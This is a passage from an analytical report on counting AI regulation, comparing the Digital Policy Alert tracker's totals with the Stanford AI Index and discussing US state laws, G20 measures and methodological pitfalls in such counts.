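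The state added laws on both subjects in September 2026. New laws set up a system for certifying independent AI evaluators and a register of AI auditors, according to Lau and colleagues. Another requires companion chatbots to have parental controls and undergo outside child safety audits. On 30 September, his last day to act on bills, Governor Gavin Newsom signed 13 more AI bills, including one that prohibits employers from leaving firing decisions to AI alone. He vetoed several others, including limits on replacing mental health workers with AI.

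The tracker marks a state bill as "adopted" once the legislature has passed it, so a bill with this status can still be vetoed. Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections* lists SB 53 as adopted from 13 September 2025, 16 days before Newsom signed it. The governor's signature, which the tracker records as a separate event, is a better basis for counting state laws.

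**New York's** RAISE Act covers many of the same subjects as SB 53. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was introduced* describes the March 2025 draft, which required developers to write a safety and security protocol before releasing a model, publish a redacted version, and keep the full version for at least five years after release.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act under an agreement to amend it, partly by creating a state office to receive developers' reports. The amending bill followed on 6 January 2026 and would largely align the act with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The description of a bill's first event therefore does not reliably show what companies will eventually have to do.

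### Other G20 members

Other G20 members range from general AI statutes to voluntary guidelines. The table describes the main measure or approach in each of seven countries.

| Country | Measure | Binding? | Stage | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Framework Act | Yes | Passed December 2024; in force since 22 January 2026 | Labels for AI-generated content; risk management and human oversight for "high-impact" AI; local representatives for large foreign providers |
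| Japan | AI Promotion Act | Yes, but without penalties | Passed 28 May 2025; fully in force since 1 September 2025 | National AI plan; a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister; companies expected to cooperate |
| Italy | Law 132/2025 | Yes | In force since 10 October 2025 | Rules for AI in health care, work and the courts; a criminal offence for harmful deepfakes; parental consent for users under 14 |
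| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023 | Not unless enacted | Introduced May 2023; passed by the Senate on 10 December 2024 and sent to the Chamber of Deputies | Duties by level of risk; bans on some uses; rights for people affected by AI decisions |
| United Kingdom | AI white paper of March 2023 | No | Government policy | Existing regulators apply five principles in their own fields |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines | No | Published November 2025 | Voluntary principles, with reliance on existing laws |
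| Canada | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27 | Never became law | Introduced June 2022; lapsed 6 January 2025 | Would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI |

South Korea and Japan both have a general AI statute in force, but only South Korea's includes fines. These can reach 30 million won (about $20,000), although the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year. Japan's law mainly organises the government's own work, but also allows it to investigate harmful uses of AI and advise companies. Readers who know only that both laws are binding and in force can tell little about how much companies have to do.

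Italy is the only one of the seven that is also subject to the EU AI Act. Its national law adds rules on matters the AI Act leaves to member states, such as criminal punishment.

AI bills can spend years in a legislature. Brazil's took 19 months to pass the Senate alone. Even after that vote, it would still have counted as "under deliberation", like Chile's AI bill. Canada's bill had been before Parliament for two and a half years when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session, which automatically stopped all unfinished government bills. Parliament never voted the bill down, so "lapsed" is more accurate than "rejected".

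The United Kingdom and India have no general AI statute, but other laws apply to AI there. In February 2026, India amended its binding rules for online platforms to require labels on realistic synthetic images, audio and video. A record organised by policy instrument can include this requirement, which a table limited to general AI laws would omit.

Governments also keep adding smaller measures. Buza and Taha report that in October 2026 Japan set up an AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council, and Canada issued a joint statement with the EU on AI safety and governance. Canada therefore still appears in the record even though its main AI bill failed.

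### Why adoption alone misleads

A count of American AI rules adopted by the end of 2024 would include at least four entries for Biden's order and one for user rights in Colorado's first AI law. None of those five has any effect today. Trump revoked the order, and Colorado delayed its law and then replaced it before its duties took effect.

Totals can also include pending bills, and a proposal like Canada's can stay in the count for years without any legal effect. A measure's latest status is a better guide to its legal effect than its adoption date, but the status still needs checking against the official text. For example, the Digital Policy Alert still listed Colorado's first law as in force after its repeal.

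## What do the totals show about the pace and spread of AI regulation?

Governments act on AI far more often than they did a few years ago. *The Fabric of AI Governance* (Giardini and Deeg, 2026) counts 1,756 domestic developments on AI between January 2020 and 22 October 2026. A development can be a law, a bill, a guideline or an enforcement case. Of these developments, 507 took place in 2026, about twelve a week, and the paper reports a fifteenfold rise in four years.

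Of the 1,756 developments, almost half (821) were still under deliberation, 759 were adopted or in force, and 176 had concluded or been rejected. These groups add up to the total, and a policy change has only one current status however many steps it has gone through, so Giardini and Deeg are probably counting policy changes rather than events.

The 759 include some documents that companies don't have to follow today, since non-binding documents can also have the status "adopted". The 176 include outcomes other than failure, because an investigation can conclude with a fine.

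### How fast is the growth?

The fifteenfold rise to 507 developments in a year started from only about 34, so a few dozen more at the start would have made the multiple much smaller. Earlier totals from the same team give a better idea of recent growth. An article from IMD, a Swiss business school, gives the tracker's count for a single year, before the team added African countries. *The Anatomy of AI Rules* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) gives another total for the period from January 2023.

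| Source | Period | Developments | Average per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMD | One year | Over 440 | About 8.5 |
| Giardini and Fritz | January 2023 to June 2024 | Over 600 | About 8 |
| Giardini and Deeg | 1 January to 22 October 2026 | 507 | About 12 |

On these figures, the pace in 2026 was roughly 50% higher than in 2023 and early 2024. Much of the fifteenfold rise therefore seems to have come early, when governments first reacted to generative AI. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a paper on how to classify AI regulation, also links the acceleration to generative AI.

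Such averages depend heavily on the start date. A related analysis on the website of Global Trade Alert, the endowment's trade project, also reports over 600 AI developments, but counts them from January 2021. That would average fewer than four a week over the longer period. Both counts can be correct if governments did little on AI in 2021 and 2022, which would fit the low starting level.

Subtracting one published total from another is riskier. The tracker's thread on regulating AI held 1,090 changes at the end of March 2025, and Giardini and Deeg's figures imply a total of 1,249 developments by the end of that year. The difference is only 159 in nine months, or about four a week, which is hard to believe because the periods before and after were much busier. The thread probably includes international declarations, which Giardini and Deeg's count of domestic developments leaves out.

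Yearly totals also depend on how the team dates a policy change. If a government proposes a bill in 2024 and parliament adopts it in 2026, the bill counts toward 2024 when dated by its first step and toward 2026 when dated by its latest. Dating by the latest step makes recent growth look steeper, because it shifts older bills that are still advancing from earlier years to the current one.

### Could wider coverage explain it?

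Some of the growth must come from changes in the tracker's coverage. The team added eight African countries in February 2025 and now monitors over 60 jurisdictions. It launched the database in April 2021, so it had to collect the 2020 entries afterwards and may have missed some.

A rough calculation suggests that the African countries alone can't explain the increase. Giardini and Deeg's totals for the United States, the EU, China, the United Kingdom and South Korea add up to 985. That leaves 771 developments for at least 55 other jurisdictions, or about 14 each. At that average, the eight African countries would account for 112. Even if all 112 fell in 2026, the remaining 395 would come to more than nine a week, slightly above the earlier pace.

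But this calculation only tests for the effect of adding countries. The team may also have become better at finding measures in places it already covered, for example by following more regulators or more US state bills. To test for that, a user could download the entries and count only those from jurisdictions and official sources that the team has followed since the start.

Some of the activity in the newly covered countries is real. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists three of the eight countries that the tracker added, Ethiopia, Ghana and Nigeria, among those with new national AI strategies. A strategy is a plan and not necessarily a set of rules, but it shows that these governments had started working on AI policy.

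### Where the developments are

The United States has the most developments, with 276 federal and 244 state, or 30% of the total. The EU has 148, China has 131, and the United Kingdom and South Korea have 93 each. These five jurisdictions account for 56% of all developments.

Activity may have become less concentrated. In the year covered by IMD, the United States had 171 of about 440 developments, or about 39%. Its share for the whole period since 2020 is lower, at 30%. Other governments may have become more active, but adding countries to the database would also lower the American share.

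A single incident can also prompt many governments to act at once. In January 2026 a dozen jurisdictions acted over Grok, the social network X's AI tool, which had produced sexualised images of people without their consent. Digital Watch's *December 2025 and January 2026 in retrospect* (2026) calls the wave of scrutiny the "Grok Shock". Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the tool. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, and the European Commission opened investigations into X under existing laws on online platforms.

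This speed was possible because many governments already had laws they could use. A surge in developments therefore need not mean a surge in new rules. A dozen separate cases about one product add as much to the total as a dozen new statutes. At the 2026 pace, a dozen developments is about a week's worth.

### What the laws require

The team also codes the texts of AI laws provision by provision to study what they say. *Handbook for the Mapping of AI Rules* (Fritz and Giardini, 2024) sets out a common vocabulary for this work, covering whom a law regulates and what it requires. A simple text search would not be enough, because laws often use different words for the same duty or the same word for different duties.

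In June 2024, Giardini and Fritz applied this vocabulary to what they considered the world's 11 most advanced AI rulebooks, from seven jurisdictions. They organised the comparison around the five OECD AI Principles, which are broad goals such as transparency and accountability that many governments have endorsed. They translated the principles into 74 kinds of regulatory requirement and checked which rulebooks contained each one.

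They found that the rulebooks differed on three levels:

- **Priorities.** Governments gave the five principles different weight, and concentrated on accountability and fairness.
- **Choice of requirement.** Governments pursuing the same principle often chose different duties.
- **Detail.** Even the same duty could differ enough between countries to make it hard for a company to comply with both versions in the same way.

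Labelling rules are an example of the third level. China and India both require labels on AI-generated content, but a label designed for one country may not meet the other's requirements.

The 2024 study is now mainly of historical interest because several rulebooks have changed since and governments have passed many more. *The Fabric of AI Governance*, by Giardini and Deeg, is a much larger study, covering 84 laws and 935 requirements from 19 jurisdictions. More than half of the requirements concern transparency and safety.

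The 935 requirements in one study are better compared with the 744 individual requirements that the Global Trade Alert analysis reports for the 11 rulebooks than with the 74 in the other study. The 74 are kinds of requirement, and a single kind can appear in many laws, so the difference between 74 and 935 should not be read as a trend.

Even the totals of 744 and 935 requirements are not comparable. The 2024 rulebooks averaged 68 requirements each, while the 84 laws in the newer study average about 11. AI laws did not shrink that much in two years, and the gap comes at least partly from how the texts were chosen. The first study picked the most advanced texts, while a larger selection will include many short laws with only a few duties on AI. Differences in how the researchers divided up the texts could also contribute.

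The main subjects sound similar in both years, but this is weak evidence that they stayed the same. In 2024, over half of the 744 requirements fell under "regulatory compliance and transparency" or "design and testing standards", policy areas in the tracker's scheme that don't correspond neatly to transparency and safety. Measuring change would require coding the same jurisdictions' laws at both dates using the same categories.

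### A stricter count

Stanford's AI Index offers a useful test of the tracker's totals because it counts only national laws related to AI that have passed. The Digital Policy Alert supplied the data using a separate automated system it built, rather than its usual entries. Stanford HAI describes the system in the appendix to its report.

An AI agent first searches a fixed list of legislative websites in the G20 countries, using terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "algorithm" in the local language. Google's Gemini model then classifies each text by whether it is AI-related legislation and by type of document. A second pass extracts details such as the law's number and status, which helps to remove duplicates. Finally, the system copies the passages that support its classification, and the AI Index team checks the included laws by hand.

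The results for 2016 to 2025 differ sharply from the tracker's totals.

| Jurisdiction | Tracker: developments, January 2020 to 22 October 2026 | AI Index: national laws passed, 2016 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | 276 | 25 |
| EU | 148 | Not included |
| China | 131 | 1 |
| South Korea | 93 | 17 |
| United Kingdom | 93 | 6 |

Among the other G20 countries, France and Japan have ten laws each, Italy nine, Germany and Russia five each, Brazil three and Australia two. Argentina, Canada and India have one each, like China. The AI Index report's text groups Russia with countries that passed "very few, if any" laws, which seems inconsistent with the five in its chart.

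The country data that Our World in Data took from the AI Index cover 18 countries, including France, Germany and Italy, but not the EU itself or Indonesia. The country totals therefore omit the EU AI Act, one of the most far-reaching AI laws in the world, but include Italy's much narrower national law.

China's total of one also results mostly from the counting rule. Government departments issued the country's five main AI measures, so none is a statute passed by the national legislature. The tracker's 131 can also include drafts, standards and enforcement cases. The search method could lower China's total further if the fixed list of websites leaves out a relevant source.

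The table shows the effect of the two rules on four individual measures, using the entries identified earlier. The zeros appear because the AI Index counts only laws passed at national level.

| Measure | Tracker entries | AI Index national laws |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | At least 5 | 0 |
| Biden's Executive Order 14110 | At least 4 | 0 |
| China's measures on AI companions | At least 3 | 0 |
| Colorado's 2024 AI law | 2 | 0 |

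These four texts have at least 14 entries in the tracker, but the AI Index's national count includes none of them. It does include the Take It Down Act, as an American AI-related law. Neither total is wrong, but countries rank very differently depending on which one is used. For example, South Korea and the United Kingdom are level in the tracker, but South Korea has almost three times as many laws as the United Kingdom in the AI Index.

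The stricter count also shows a different pace. The AI Index found no AI-related laws in the G20 countries in 2016 and 11 in 2025. Its country figures add up to 96, which leaves 85 for 2017 to 2024, an average of almost 11 a year, so at least one of those years must have matched or exceeded 2025. National parliaments are passing more AI laws than they did a decade ago, but these figures show no surge in 2025.

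This total is not comparable with those in older editions of the AI Index. The previous edition covered 116 geographic areas and searched the title or text of laws for the single term "artificial intelligence", according to Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2024* (2025). The 2026 edition covers fewer places but searches for more terms, so a country's total could change without its parliament passing any new laws.

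### State laws and the weight of a law

The AI Index has the larger total for US states. Its own search of all 50 state legislatures' websites found 150 AI-related laws passed in 2025 alone, 20 of them in California. Its state figures for 2016 to 2025 add up to 416 laws, with none in Missouri or Rhode Island.

The tracker lists only 244 state developments over almost seven years, and these can include bills that never passed. Even if all of them were laws, the total would be far below 416. The tracker therefore covers only part of what states do on AI.

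The AI Index counts any state law whose final text contains the words "artificial intelligence", even when AI is only a small part of the law. It also adds laws from a list kept by MultiState, a company that tracks state legislation. The Digital Policy Alert instead selects measures that affect the digital economy, so it would probably leave out many laws on subjects such as schools or a state's own use of AI.

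State lawmaking on AI grew quickly through 2024 and more slowly in 2025. The previous edition's summary, Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*, gives one law in 2016, 49 in 2023 and 131 in 2024. The rise to 150 in 2025 would be about 15%, though the two editions' counting methods may not be exactly the same.

More laws do not necessarily mean stricter rules. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 protects people's right to own and use computing resources, including AI tools, and limits the government's power to restrict them. The EU's Digital Omnibus postponed duties for high-risk AI, and Trump's January 2025 order aimed to remove barriers to AI development. The tracker records the last two as new policy changes, just as it would record new restrictions.

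Stanford HAI warns that a single major law can have more impact than dozens of narrow ones. This matters in its own count, which puts Italy, with nine laws, well ahead of China but leaves out China's five main AI measures.
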